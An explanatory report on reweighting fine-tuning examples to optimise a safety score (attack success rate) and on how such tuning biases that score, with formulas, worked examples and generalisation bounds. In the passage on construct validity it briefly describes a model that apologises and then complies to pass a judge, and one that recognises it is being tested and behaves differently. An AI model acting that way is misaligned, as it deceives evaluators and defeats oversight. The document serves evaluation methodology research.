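# Tuning training-example weights to a safety score, and whether the score stays reliable

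## What does it mean to tune example weights to a safety score?

Example reweighting is a machine-learning technique that makes some training examples count more than others, whereas ordinary training gives them all the same influence. Each example has a number, its example weight, that multiplies its contribution to training. A developer can set the weights by hand or search for the weights that produce the model with the best score on a separate test. If that test is a safety evaluation, such as a list of dangerous requests that the model ought to refuse, the developer is tuning the example weights to a safety score. The model may well become safer, but because the score was used to choose the weights, it is no longer independent evidence of how safe the model is.

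### Training loss and example weights

A language model learns by adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, to reduce a training loss, which is high when the model fits its examples badly. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task or a style, an example is usually a prompt paired with the answer the model should learn to give. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, a method for keeping a model safe through fine-tuning, use a standard loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the paired answer, averaged over the answer's length. With weights, the total over *n* examples becomes

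$$L(\theta; w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, z_i for the i-th example, ℓ for the loss on that example and w_i for its weight. Equal weights give ordinary training. A weight of zero removes the example, which is why *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats data selection as a hard version of reweighting. Weights need not be individual, either. Shen and colleagues learn one for every example, while *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) splits the training data into groups and learns one per group.

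The technique predates its use for safety. *Metric-Optimized Example Weights* (Zhao, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2019) addresses two problems: training data often differ from the data a model is later used on, and the training loss often poorly reflects what the developer cares about. In a small simulated classification task, the goal was to minimize false alarms while still catching 95% of the true cases. Learned weights raised precision, the share of alarms that were correct, from 20.8% to 23.2%, where the best attainable was 25%.

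Both problems occur when someone fine-tunes a model that already refuses harmful requests. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a harmless dataset about writing database queries, and the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.5% to 18.5%. When they added 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs to the dataset, the share was 96.7%. Deleting those pairs would therefore undo most of the damage but not all of it, so the weights on innocent-looking examples may matter too.

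Suppose a developer in that position has 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Some are harmful, but nobody has labelled which, and reading them all would cost too much. (Shen and colleagues used a larger mixture of 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones.) The developer also has a refusal test of 200 harmful prompts that a safe model should turn down, and decides to adjust the 10,000 example weights based on the test results.

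### From harmful prompts to a score

To run the test, the developer sends each of the 200 prompts to the model, collects the answers, and passes every prompt and answer to a judge. The judge returns 1 if the answer counts as harmful and 0 if it does not. The average of those verdicts is the attack success rate, or ASR, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_V(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c\big(f_\theta(x_j),\, x_j\big)$$

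Here V is the set of test prompts, m is their number, x_j is one of them, f_θ(x_j) is the model's answer and c is the judge. The formula follows *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard collection of 510 harmful behaviours for testing models. If the judge marks 12 of the 200 answers as harmful, the ASR is 6%, and a single changed verdict moves it by half a percentage point. Published tests are not much bigger. The two that Zhang and colleagues used have 330 and 520 prompts. The word "attack" comes from red teaming, the practice of testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Many attacks disguise the request, but an undisguised harmful prompt counts as the simplest kind.

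The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot harmful text, or an LLM judge, meaning a second language model that grades the first one's answers. The choice of judge can change the score considerably. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic judges the same answers, 520 from each of two Llama models under one attack. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One model wrote an obviously joking news item about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false, but phrase matching counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained no refusal. Mazeika and colleagues found that the answer length the tester allows could also change the ASR from phrase matching by up to 30%. A developer who tunes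 weights to the score is therefore tuning them to a particular judge and particular test settings, as well as to the prompts.

An ASR is also a black-box metric. A developer can compute it for a finished model, but because it counts yes-or-no verdicts on generated text, it can't be differentiated, meaning that no one can calculate how a tiny change in the parameters would change it. Standard training depends on such derivatives, so the developer must either try many weightings and compare the scores or replace the ASR with a smooth substitute. Shen and colleagues use a substitute that measures how well the model fits a set of safe answers. Because this validation loss is smooth, a developer can estimate the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the example weights, taken through the whole training process.

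### The two nested problems

The developer's task contains one optimisation inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training with the weights fixed:

$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

The outer problem is the choice of weights:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \ \mathrm{ASR}_V\big(\hat\theta(w)\big)$$

The notation "arg min" means the value that makes the expression after it as small as possible. Together, the equations describe training the model on the 10,000 examples with every possible set of weights, then choosing the set whose trained model gives the fewest harmful answers to the 200 prompts. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, hence the name bilevel reweighting. Zhao and colleagues write the same pair of equations for any metric, except that their outer equation maximises a score instead of minimising a failure rate.

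A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score of 0% on the outer problem as written, so the problem also needs a condition on usefulness. Zhang and colleagues, who use weights of 0 and 1 to select safety examples, add a term to the outer objective that keeps the model's behaviour on its ordinary task close to what it was before the repair.

Learned weights tend to favour examples that resemble the validation data. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* uses this tendency to check whether its method works. Its validation set for a small Llama model contains only "chosen" responses, the kind the model should imitate, so a working method should give more weight to the chosen responses in the training data. The same tendency makes the method useful to the developer but also risky. If the 200 prompts cover fraud and malware but hardly touch on self-harm, the score provides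 little signal for lowering the weights of harmful examples about self-harm.

The 200 prompts affect the model only through the weights, which gives some protection against overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of particular items and does worse on new ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that fitting a model's many parameters directly to a small validation set invites this. To avoid it, they fit the parameters on the larger training set and use the validation set to choose only a handful of numbers, from which a formula computes every example's weight. A developer who tunes all 10,000 weights separately loses much of that protection, because there are then fifty adjustable numbers for each verdict.

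### Two meanings of "held out"

In textbook practice, training data are used to fit the parameters, validation data to help choose between candidate models, and test data to evaluate the chosen model. People call both validation and test data "held out", but the difference between them matters here because only validation data influence which model is chosen.

The 200 prompts are not among the 10,000 examples, and the inner problem never trains on them, but their score determined which weights were chosen. This report calls data used this way a validation set. A sealed test set is data that has influenced no choice about the model before the final measurement, including the weights, the length of training, and the decision to stop looking for something better. HarmBench has an official split of this kind, with 100 behaviours for validation and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning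 on the test behaviours or on anything with the same meaning.

If the developer opens a sealed set, dislikes the result and adjusts the example weights, that set becomes validation data. Repeating this cycle, so that each new query depends on earlier results, is called adaptive reuse.

Reweighting examples is only one way to tune a model to a safety score. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist interpreted the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on how it tested the models, as describing a process in which Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and used the results to decide what to do next. nostalgebraist also inferred an unstated rule that Anthropic would continue until a model passed enough of the evaluations, then release it. Under that rule, the released model would pass because the process continued until a model passed, even if the training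 data contained none of the evaluation prompts.

### Three questions about a tuned score

Asking whether a tuned safety score is "reliable" runs together three questions, and a test can fail on one while holding up on another.

*Is this model's score biased?* *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds across a whole population of harmful prompts. An estimate from any sample of 200 prompts will differ from that probability by some amount. If the prompts played no part in producing the model, these errors average out over many samples. They no longer do after tuning, because the outer problem selects for weightings whose models did well on these 200 prompts, whether through real improvement or by chance. A tuned ASR of 2% might correspond to 5% on fresh prompts from the same source.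 The generalisation gap is the difference between the validation score and the expected score on fresh items of the same kind.

Measuring that gap takes some care. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test sets for two famous image-recognition benchmarks and split the change in error between the old set S and the new set S′ into parts:

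$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

D and D′ are the populations the two sets are drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of having adapted the model to S, the second is any difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third is chance variation in drawing the new sample. Recht and colleagues call the first bracket the adaptivity gap and use "generalization gap" only for the third, but terms vary between papers. A developer who writes 200 new prompts and sees the ASR go up can't yet conclude that the tuning is responsible, because the new prompts may be harder.

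*Does the score still predict other safety tests and real use?* A model may refuse fresh prompts of the same kind just as often as the prompts used for tuning and still be no safer in use. This is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. One can check whether the score correlates with other tests of the same property (convergent validity) or with outcomes outside the test (criterion validity). Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a tester defines bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A test could measure this perfectly and still have no bearing on safety. A tuned refusal test can go wrong less visibly. The weights might favour examples that teach the model to open with an apology and then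 comply, which would pass a judge that looks for apologies. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness). Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces overfitting but does not fix these problems.

The 200 prompts can still be used to test other models. The tuned model's score is biased because that model depends on the prompts. If another team fine-tunes its own model without using the prompts, the scores on them or anything derived from either, that model's ASR is as good an estimate as it would have been if nobody had tuned to the test. The test is therefore sound for the other team's model, provided it was valid to begin with. Comparing the two models' scores directly is still unfair, since only the tuned model's score is biased.

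A model can easily lose its independence from the validation data without anyone noticing. Shen and colleagues show that example rankings learned with a small model, Pythia-2.8B, also work for choosing the training data of a larger one, Merlinite-7B, and they point out that a developer can reuse the selected data for all later fine-tuning on the same dataset. Reuse saves computing time, but every model trained this way depends on the original validation data, even if nobody ever ran that data on the model.

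Comparisons between models sometimes remain reliable after heavy use of a test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed keeping them locked away, and that the rankings of image models still carried over to other datasets far better than the accuracy figures did. But the builders of those models had all competed on the same public benchmarks. The stability of their rankings is therefore weak grounds for trusting a comparison between a model with 10,000 training-example weights fitted to a test and a rival whose makers never saw that test.

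## How are the weights found?

Following the two nested equations literally would mean training a model with every possible set of weights, which is impossible. One practical method is to control all the weights through a few numbers, train a model for each setting worth trying, and choose between the settings using only the models' scores. This works with any score, including an ASR. Another is to keep a separate weight for every example or data source and use derivatives to decide whether to raise or lower each one. This method can handle far more weights, but it requires a smooth validation loss.

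### Training a model for each candidate

In Metric-Optimized Example Weights, Zhao and colleagues compute every example's weight from a short list of numbers, α:

$$w(x, y; \alpha) = c\,\pi(y)\,\sigma\big(z(x,y)^{\top}\alpha\big)$$

Here x is the example's input, y is its label, and z(x,y) is a short numerical summary of both. The summary comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. Multiplying the summary by α gives a single number, which the S-shaped function σ squeezes to between 0 and 1. The factor π(y) corrects for labels that are more common in the validation data than in the training data, and c fixes the overall scale. Choosing α therefore sets every weight at once. The search for a good α goes as follows:

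1. Draw K values of α at random.
2. For each value, compute the weights and train a model with them.
3. Score each model on the validation set.
4. Fit a Gaussian process to all the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives a predicted score, with a range of uncertainty, for any α not yet tried.
5. Pick the α whose range has the highest top end, which favours values that look promising or lie far from anything tried. Pretend that it scored at the bottom of its range, refit, and pick another, until there are K new candidates.
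6. Return to step 2. After B batches, keep the model with the best validation score.

Most of the experiments used ten batches of 20 trained models, or 200 in total. For the developer with 200 harmful prompts, that would mean 200 fine-tuning runs and 40,000 answers to generate and judge.

Zhao and colleagues keep α short because the method can only pick the best value it tries, and 200 tries can cover a space of a few dimensions but not of many. A short α also limits how much validation data the method needs. When they predicted wine prices, the test error fell as α grew to about eight numbers. Beyond 14 numbers, even the validation performance got worse because the search no longer found good values. With eight numbers, the test error was 46.3%, compared with 52.0% for the best of 200 unweighted models. This comparison is fair because the unweighted models had just as many chances at a lucky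 validation score.

In the simulated task described earlier, learned weights raised precision from 20.8% to 23.2%. Weights that corrected only for the difference between the training and validation data raised it to 21.8%. The rest of the gain, more than half, presumably came from fitting the weights to the metric itself. The learned weights favoured negative examples and those near the centre of the data. On handwritten digits, the benefit shrank as the classifier grew. Language models are far more flexible than any of these classifiers, so they may not show similar gains.

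Language-model developers use the same kind of search, Bayesian optimisation, to choose how much of each data source to include. *DUET* (2025) applies it to fine-tuning, using noisy scores from a task whose data the developer can't see. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) sorts the training data into clusters, then alternates between training models on candidate mixtures and improving a predictor of their performance, which it uses to find better candidates. Training runs are still the main use of compute. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) reduces this compute by choosing the model size for each trial along with the mixture. It reaches the best downstream performance 2.6 times faster than earlier methods that also combine low-compute and high-compute trials.

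Tuning only a few weights can still produce a lopsided result. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that automated methods tend to overfit the validation distribution. One of them, RegMix, put 87% of the weight on web pages and 2% on English Wikipedia, while the paper's own method put 59% and 31% on them. But RegMix averaged 48.2% on other tasks and the paper's method averaged 48.5%, a difference that is only weak evidence that the lopsided mixture did any harm.

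### Solving equations for the weights

Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Iterative Example Weighting*, avoid the repeated training by solving for the weights directly. Their method works for classifiers, with any score that depends only on the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. An example's weight depends only on its class and its cluster, so with m classes and L clusters there are L × m numbers to find. They restrict the weights this way to avoid overfitting a small validation sample.

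Hiranandani and colleagues find the weights by scoring L × m "probing" classifiers on the validation set. Each score gives one linear equation, because the classifier's weighted training results should add up to its validation score. Suppose a filter labels prompts as harmful or safe, the score is accuracy, and there is a single cluster. Harmful prompts make up 20% of the training data but 50% of the validation data. A probe that labels everything harmful is right on 20% of the training data and 50% of the validation data, so 0.2 × w_harmful = 0.5 and w_harmful = 2.5. A probe that labels everything safe is right on 80% of the training data and 50% of the validation data, so 0.8 × w_safe = 0.5 and w_safe = 0.625.

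Without retraining the existing filter, the developer then multiplies its probabilities by these weights and chooses the label with the larger product. If the filter gives a prompt a 25% chance of being harmful, the products are 0.625 for "harmful" and 0.47 for "safe", so the label changes to harmful. In experiments, Hiranandani and colleagues blend such trivial probes with an existing classifier. For scores that are not simple weighted sums, they repeat the procedure with probes close to the current classifier, where the score is almost linear. On census data with deliberately unreliable labels, the method reached 0.685 on a metric that balances accuracy across classes. An older method that retrains in every round reached 0.682 and took five times as long.

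The method could tune a classifier that screens a chatbot's prompts or answers, but not the chatbot itself. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes to probe, and the ASR of its free-form answers can't be computed from a confusion matrix.

### Following the hypergradient

A developer tuning a separate weight for each of 10,000 examples needs to know how a small change in each weight would affect the validation loss. The hypergradient contains these 10,000 effects.

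The cheapest version looks only one training step ahead. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on training example i, a list of how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. A training step with step size η moves the parameters against the weighted sum of these gradients:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

If g_V is the gradient of the validation loss at θ′, the chain rule gives

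$$\frac{\partial L_V(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\; g_V \cdot g_i$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When the product is positive, learning from example i also lowers the validation loss, so the example's weight should increase.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and three training examples: a refusal of a dangerous request, a harmful answer, and an ordinary database query. Each example starts with a weight of one third, η is 0.1, and g_V is (2, 1). Each new weight is the old weight minus that example's hypergradient.

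| Training example | Gradient g_i | g_V · g_i | Hypergradient | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Harmful answer | (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.3 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Database query | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, the three gradients cancel out, so a training step changes nothing. With the new weights, they add up to (0.9, 0), and a step lowers the first parameter by 0.09 and the validation loss by about 0.18. The refusal gained weight because its gradient points in a similar direction to the validation gradient, and the harmful answer lost weight because its gradient points against it. The calculation didn't use the fact that one answer was harmful, so a harmful example with a gradient like the refusal's would have gained just as much weight.

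In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) perform a version of this update at every training step. They take a small batch of examples, start all its weights at zero, compute the hypergradient, set any negative weights to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one. Then they take the actual training step with these weights. Training takes about three times as long as usual. In the example above, this rule would give all the weight to the refusal and none to the database query, which is harmless but doesn't lower the validation loss. A developer who wants to keep the model good at databases must therefore include that skill in the validation loss.

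Ren and colleagues prove that, with smooth losses and a small enough step size, the validation loss never rises from one step to the next, but this guarantee covers only the validation examples. Ren and colleagues also assume that the training set contains the validation set, because this uses more information. A developer who wants to report a safety score on the validation examples could not allow this, since the model would be training on them directly.

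#### Looking further ahead

An example's effect on a single training step may differ from its effect on the finished model. Unrolling, also called iterative differentiation, records a series of training steps and applies the chain rule backwards through all of them. The memory this takes grows with the number of steps, as Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud explain in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019). Keeping only a few steps saves memory but can bias the result.

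Implicit differentiation ignores the path and considers only where training ends. At that point the weighted gradients of the training examples cancel out. If the developer raises one weight slightly, that example pulls the parameters away until the other examples balance it again. How far they move depends on how sharply the training loss curves, which the Hessian, H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes. The hypergradient is then

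$$\frac{\partial L_V}{\partial w_i} = -\, g_V^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

This formula replaces the step size in the earlier one with the inverse of the Hessian, which can reverse the outcome. In the worked example, suppose that the training loss curves ten times as sharply in the first parameter as in the second, so that H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse turns g_V from (2, 1) into (0.2, 1). The hypergradients become −1.2 for the refusal, −0.6 for the harmful answer and +1.8 for the database query, so now the harmful answer gains weight and the query loses it. The damage from the harmful answer came through the first parameter, which barely moves in the long run. I chose these numbers to produce a reversal, but they show why a method based on a single training step can give different results from one based on the whole of training.

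The Hessian is also enormous. For a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 64 billion billion entries, and *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) notes that even storing it is infeasible for modern networks. Lorraine and colleagues instead approximate its inverse with the Neumann series, which only requires multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Software can do this without constructing the matrix. They show that using the first few terms amounts to unrolling the same number of steps from the trained model, but memory use stays constant, which let them tune millions of settings at once. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* warns that the approximation can become unstable if its step size is wrong.

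A more exact calculation would not remove the error from having a small validation set. Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much the hypergradient varies with the examples drawn. The limit shrinks with more training and validation data, or with averaging over several splits of the data, but not with more training steps.

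*BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies implicit differentiation to language-model pretraining by computing the hypergradient on a small stand-in for the target model. A second small network, the score model, learns to assign the weights, and the target model then trains on the top-scoring 20% of the data. For a target with a billion parameters, the stand-in and the score model are both based on a 160-million-parameter model. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 47.9%, compared with 46.4% for randomly selected data. Like Zhao and colleagues' method, *BLISS* computes weights from a function, but its function has millions of adjustable numbers instead of a handful, so it lacks the protection that a short α gives. The validation set was a separate word-prediction dataset, so the gain on the nine tasks does not come from tuning to those tasks.

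*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* does not use the Hessian. The method changes one weight at a time, retrains the model, measures how the parameters changed, and combines that with the validation gradient. Each round needs one training run per weight plus one more. That is practical for the two weights in the paper's language-model experiment, but 10,000 weights would take 10,001 runs per round.

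### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

Penalty methods need only ordinary gradients, which makes them easier to use on large models. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, apply one to data sources, giving each source s a share p_s of the training data. If L_s is the average loss on that source, the problem becomes

$$\min_{p,\,\theta}\; L_V(\theta) + \rho\Big[\sum_s p_s L_s(\theta) - \min_u \sum_s p_s L_s(u)\Big]$$

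The method trains one copy of the model, u, on only the weighted training data and another, θ, on both the training and validation data. The bracket measures how much worse θ fits the training data than u does. A large penalty ρ keeps that gap small, so θ stays close to a model that the training data alone could have produced.

Each round updates u, then θ, then the shares. The derivative for source s is ρ[L_s(θ) − L_s(u)], before an adjustment that keeps the shares positive and makes them add up to one. A source's share goes up if the copy that learned from the validation data fits that source better than the other copy. In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues then draw a training set according to the learned shares and fine-tune the target model on it.

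The final step, training a new model, matters for a safety score because copy θ has learned directly from the validation data. A developer who deployed θ instead would have used the validation set as training data.

In small tests with GPT-2, the learned shares behaved as intended. When the validation set was 60% Chinese and 40% English and the training data were split evenly, the shares came close to 60:40. The method also gave minimal weight to a source in which Pan and colleagues had replaced every answer with a full stop. They then used the method to select 20,000 examples from ten sources for the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-32B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 87.1%, compared with 78.1% when all sources had equal weight. On the harder MATH benchmark, it was 59.8%, compared with 54.0%.

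These results support the method better than its convergence proof does, because the proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, which curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. The losses of large neural networks do not have this shape. The learned shares are partly specific to the model. Shares learned on Llama-3-8B raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation test, from 7.85 to 8.05, but shares for different model families varied considerably.

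Source-level weights are too coarse for some safety problems. If a large, mostly harmless source contains a few harmful examples, the developer can only keep or reduce the weight of the whole source. SEAL avoids this by learning a weight for each example.

### How much each method draws from the validation set

| Method | Adjustable numbers | Use of the validation set | Derivatives needed | Can use an ASR directly? |
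|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a weighting function | 2 to 30 in the experiments | One score per trained model, usually 200 | None of the score | Yes |
| Linear equations | Classes × clusters | One score per probing classifier, repeated for complex metrics | None of the score | No, only scores based on a confusion matrix |
| One-step hypergradient | One per example | A validation gradient at every training step | First and second | No |
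| Implicit hypergradient | Up to millions | A validation gradient at every weight update | First and second | No |
| Penalty method | 10 or 18 source weights in the main experiments | A validation gradient at every step | First only | No |

The number of queries understates the difference between these methods. An ASR on 200 prompts can take only 201 values, so the developer learns very little from each query. One hypergradient contains a separate number for each of the 10,000 weights. A search that queries the score 200 times may therefore fit the test less closely than a gradient method does in a few updates. How much a tuned score overstates safety depends on both the number of adjustable weights and the size of the test.

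### What a smooth loss leaves out

The two hypergradient methods and the penalty method need a smooth loss, so a developer who uses one of them has to choose a substitute for the ASR. The usual substitute is the loss on a set of safe reference answers, which can fall while the ASR rises.

Suppose a model always gives its most likely answer, and for each of two prompts it can either produce the reference refusal or comply. Before reweighting, the probability of refusal is 60% for the first prompt and 55% for the second. Afterwards it is 90% and 45%. The average loss falls from 0.55 to 0.45, but the model now complies with the second prompt, so the ASR rises from 0% to 50%. The loss fell because the model became more confident in refusing the first prompt, but this didn't affect the ASR, which depends only on whether the model refuses or complies.

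The substitute also depends on the wording of the reference answers. A model that refuses politely in different words may get a high loss, although any judge would pass its answer. A model may also assign a high probability to a refusal's opening words and still generate an answer that becomes unsafe later, because the loss is computed on the reference answer rather than on the model's own output.

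Experiments on ordinary classifiers suggest how much performance is lost when a method can't target the chosen metric. On the census data, Hiranandani and colleagues' method, which can target the balanced metric, scored 0.685, and Ren and colleagues' method, which can't, scored 0.668. Pan and colleagues warn that optimising data weights for a single loss may produce a model that is weaker in other respects, such as safety or ethics, and recommend using several objectives and further alignment training.

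With a substitute for the ASR, the 200-prompt test can still give an unbiased score if the safe reference answers belong to prompts outside the test and are not derived from it, because the weights then never depend on the ASR. The score is no longer unbiased if the developer runs the method with several settings and keeps whichever model has the lowest ASR.

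## How far can the tuned score overstate results on fresh prompts?

Fresh prompts here are new prompts from the same distribution as the developer's 200, perhaps written by the same authors following the same instructions. How far does the tuned ASR tend to fall below the ASR on fresh prompts?

### The best of 100 equal candidates

Suppose the developer tries 100 weightings and none of them makes any difference. Every trained model would give harmful answers to 10% of all prompts of this kind. The scores on the 200 prompts will still vary by chance, and the standard error gives the typical size of that variation:

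$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

The standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors below the mean, so the best score should be around 10 − 2.5 × 2.1 = 4.7%. The true distribution is slightly lopsided at such low rates, and an exact calculation gives 5.1%. The developer would report an ASR of about 5% and conclude that reweighting had halved the failure rate. On 200 fresh prompts, the same model would score 10%, give or take 2 points.

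Real candidates all start from the same model and learn from mostly the same data, so a prompt that gets a harmful answer from one will probably get one from many others. Because of these shared errors, the candidates' scores differ less by chance, and picking the best score overstates safety by less. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner would show a little over 6%, instead of the 5% it would show if they were independent.

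Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true ASRs vary around 10% by about as much as the chance errors do, the winner will score roughly 3% and have a true ASR of roughly 6%. In that case the tuning has made the model safer, but only about four of the seven percentage points of apparent improvement are real.

### A limit for a fixed list of candidates

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, prove a limit that needs no assumption about how good or how similar the candidates are. If a developer draws up a list of T weightings, trains a model with each and keeps the one with the best score on m validation items, then

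$$\text{expected gap} \le s\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{2m}}$$

Here s is the range of the loss on one item, which is 1 for an ASR because each verdict is either 0 or 1. For 100 candidates and 200 prompts, the limit is √(4.605/400) = 0.107, or 10.7 percentage points. That is about twice the gap in the example, mainly because the limit must hold even for a true ASR of 50%, where chance variation is largest. At 50%, the best of 100 independent candidates would score about 9 points better than its true ASR.

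The table repeats the calculation for other searches, again with independent candidates that all have a true ASR of 10%.

| Candidates | Prompts | Average best score | Gap (points) | Limit on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 6.9% | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 5.1% | 4.9 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.9% | 6.1 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 8.4% | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Trying ten times as many candidates adds a point or two to the gap, while using ten times as many prompts cuts it by two thirds. The formula doesn't include the number of example weights, so by this measure, choosing among 100 settings of 10,000 weights is no riskier than choosing among 100 settings of a single weight.

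The proof assumes that the list of candidates is independent of the validation data. A Gaussian-process search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier scores to pick later candidates, and this adaptive reuse of the data can widen the gap further. The limit also applies to the average gap over many possible validation sets, so the gap on a single set can exceed it.

### Why a short list of weighting numbers helps

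Zhao and colleagues, whose method computes every example's weight from a few numbers, prove a limit on something else: how much worse the chosen weighting is than the best one available. With d weighting numbers and N validation items, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \ln N}{N}}$$

The score can be unreliable even when the shortfall is small. In the example of 100 equal candidates, the shortfall is zero because no weighting is better than any other, yet the score is still 5 points too low. The formula does show why d should be small when validation data are scarce. For an ASR and eight weighting numbers, the full version of the limit is about 55 points with 200 prompts and about 9 points with 12,000. These figures allow a 5% chance of failure. They also leave out a term for how sensitive the trained model is to the weighting, so the real limits are higher.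 The figures apply to an exhaustive search of a fixed grid, not to the Gaussian-process search that Zhao and colleagues used.

Zhao and colleagues looked for overfitting in their wine-price experiment, which had 12,000 validation items. When they raised the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000, the gap between the validation and test errors did not widen. But with that much data, the gap had little room to widen. For a score between 0 and 1, the same increase in candidates raises the fixed-list limit only from 1.4 to 1.7 points. With 200 prompts, the limit would rise from 10.7 to 13.1 points.

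In another of their tasks, judging the quality of web pages, the validation set contained 10,000 pages, and the validation and test scores of 200 candidates had a correlation of 0.97. A developer can pick good candidates reliably from scores that accurate, even though the winner's own score is still slightly too high.

In one of the wine results, overfitting appeared slightly worse with fewer weighting numbers, which seems to contradict the theory. Zhao and colleagues suggest that with many weighting numbers, the search behaves almost like random guessing and seldom homes in on a promising region, so it fits less closely and therefore overfits less.

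### Stability and hypergradient tuning

A hypergradient method isn't restricted to a list of candidate weightings. Bao and colleagues bound the gap for this case using stability, which measures how much the result of tuning depends on any single validation item.

A tuning method is β-stable if replacing any one of the 200 validation prompts, while keeping the training data the same, changes the final model's expected loss on any given prompt by at most β. Bao and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the loss on fresh prompts and the validation loss is then also at most β. For example, if β is 0.02, the validation loss is on average at most 0.02 lower than the loss on fresh prompts.

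Suppose we replace one validation prompt with a fresh one and tune again. The second run never used the original prompt, so that prompt is effectively fresh for the second model. The difference between the two models' losses on it is what the first model gained from having it in the validation set. Stability limits this gain to β for every prompt, and the gap is the average gain, so the gap is also at most β.

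The next step is to find β for a particular method. Bao and colleagues analyse unrolling, with K inner training steps before each update of the weights. If there are T such updates, or outer steps, and each uses a random validation item, the gap grows roughly as

$$\frac{T^{\kappa}}{m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(1+\eta\gamma)^{2K}}{m}$$

The left-hand expression gives the dependence on outer steps and the right-hand one the dependence on inner steps. The exponent κ is between 0 and 1, η is the inner step size, and γ measures how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change. (Anyone consulting the papers should check the notation. Bao and colleagues use T for outer steps and K for inner steps, but the later stability papers discussed below use them the other way round.)

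These expressions have m in the denominator because a random draw picks the replaced item only one time in m. More outer steps give more chances to draw it and more time for its effect to spread. If two training runs have slightly different parameters, each inner step can multiply the difference by up to 1 + ηγ, so K steps can multiply it by up to (1 + ηγ)^K. A small change in the example weights may then produce a very different model.

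This exponential growth soon makes the limit too large to be useful. If ηγ is 0.1, the factor (1 + ηγ)^{2K} is about 7 after 10 inner steps and about 190 million after 100, but an ASR can't be wrong by more than 100 points. If the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the limit rises only with K², and if the loss is strongly convex, the limit stops rising with K.

Increasing the validation set from 200 prompts to 800 halves the limit for a fixed list but quarters the limit for unrolling, if the number of steps stays the same. Bao and colleagues conclude that unrolling can be the better choice when there are many weights, plenty of validation data and a sensible number of steps. A developer with 200 prompts and 10,000 weights has many weights but may not meet the other two conditions.

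#### Disputes about the proofs

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* that Bao and colleagues' proof has "technical flaws" because it treats the trained model as if it didn't depend on the example weights. The objection is not clearly right. Bao and colleagues' theorem applies its smoothness conditions to the validation loss as a function of the weights, including the trained model's dependence on them, and a separate theorem shows how large the resulting constants can be.

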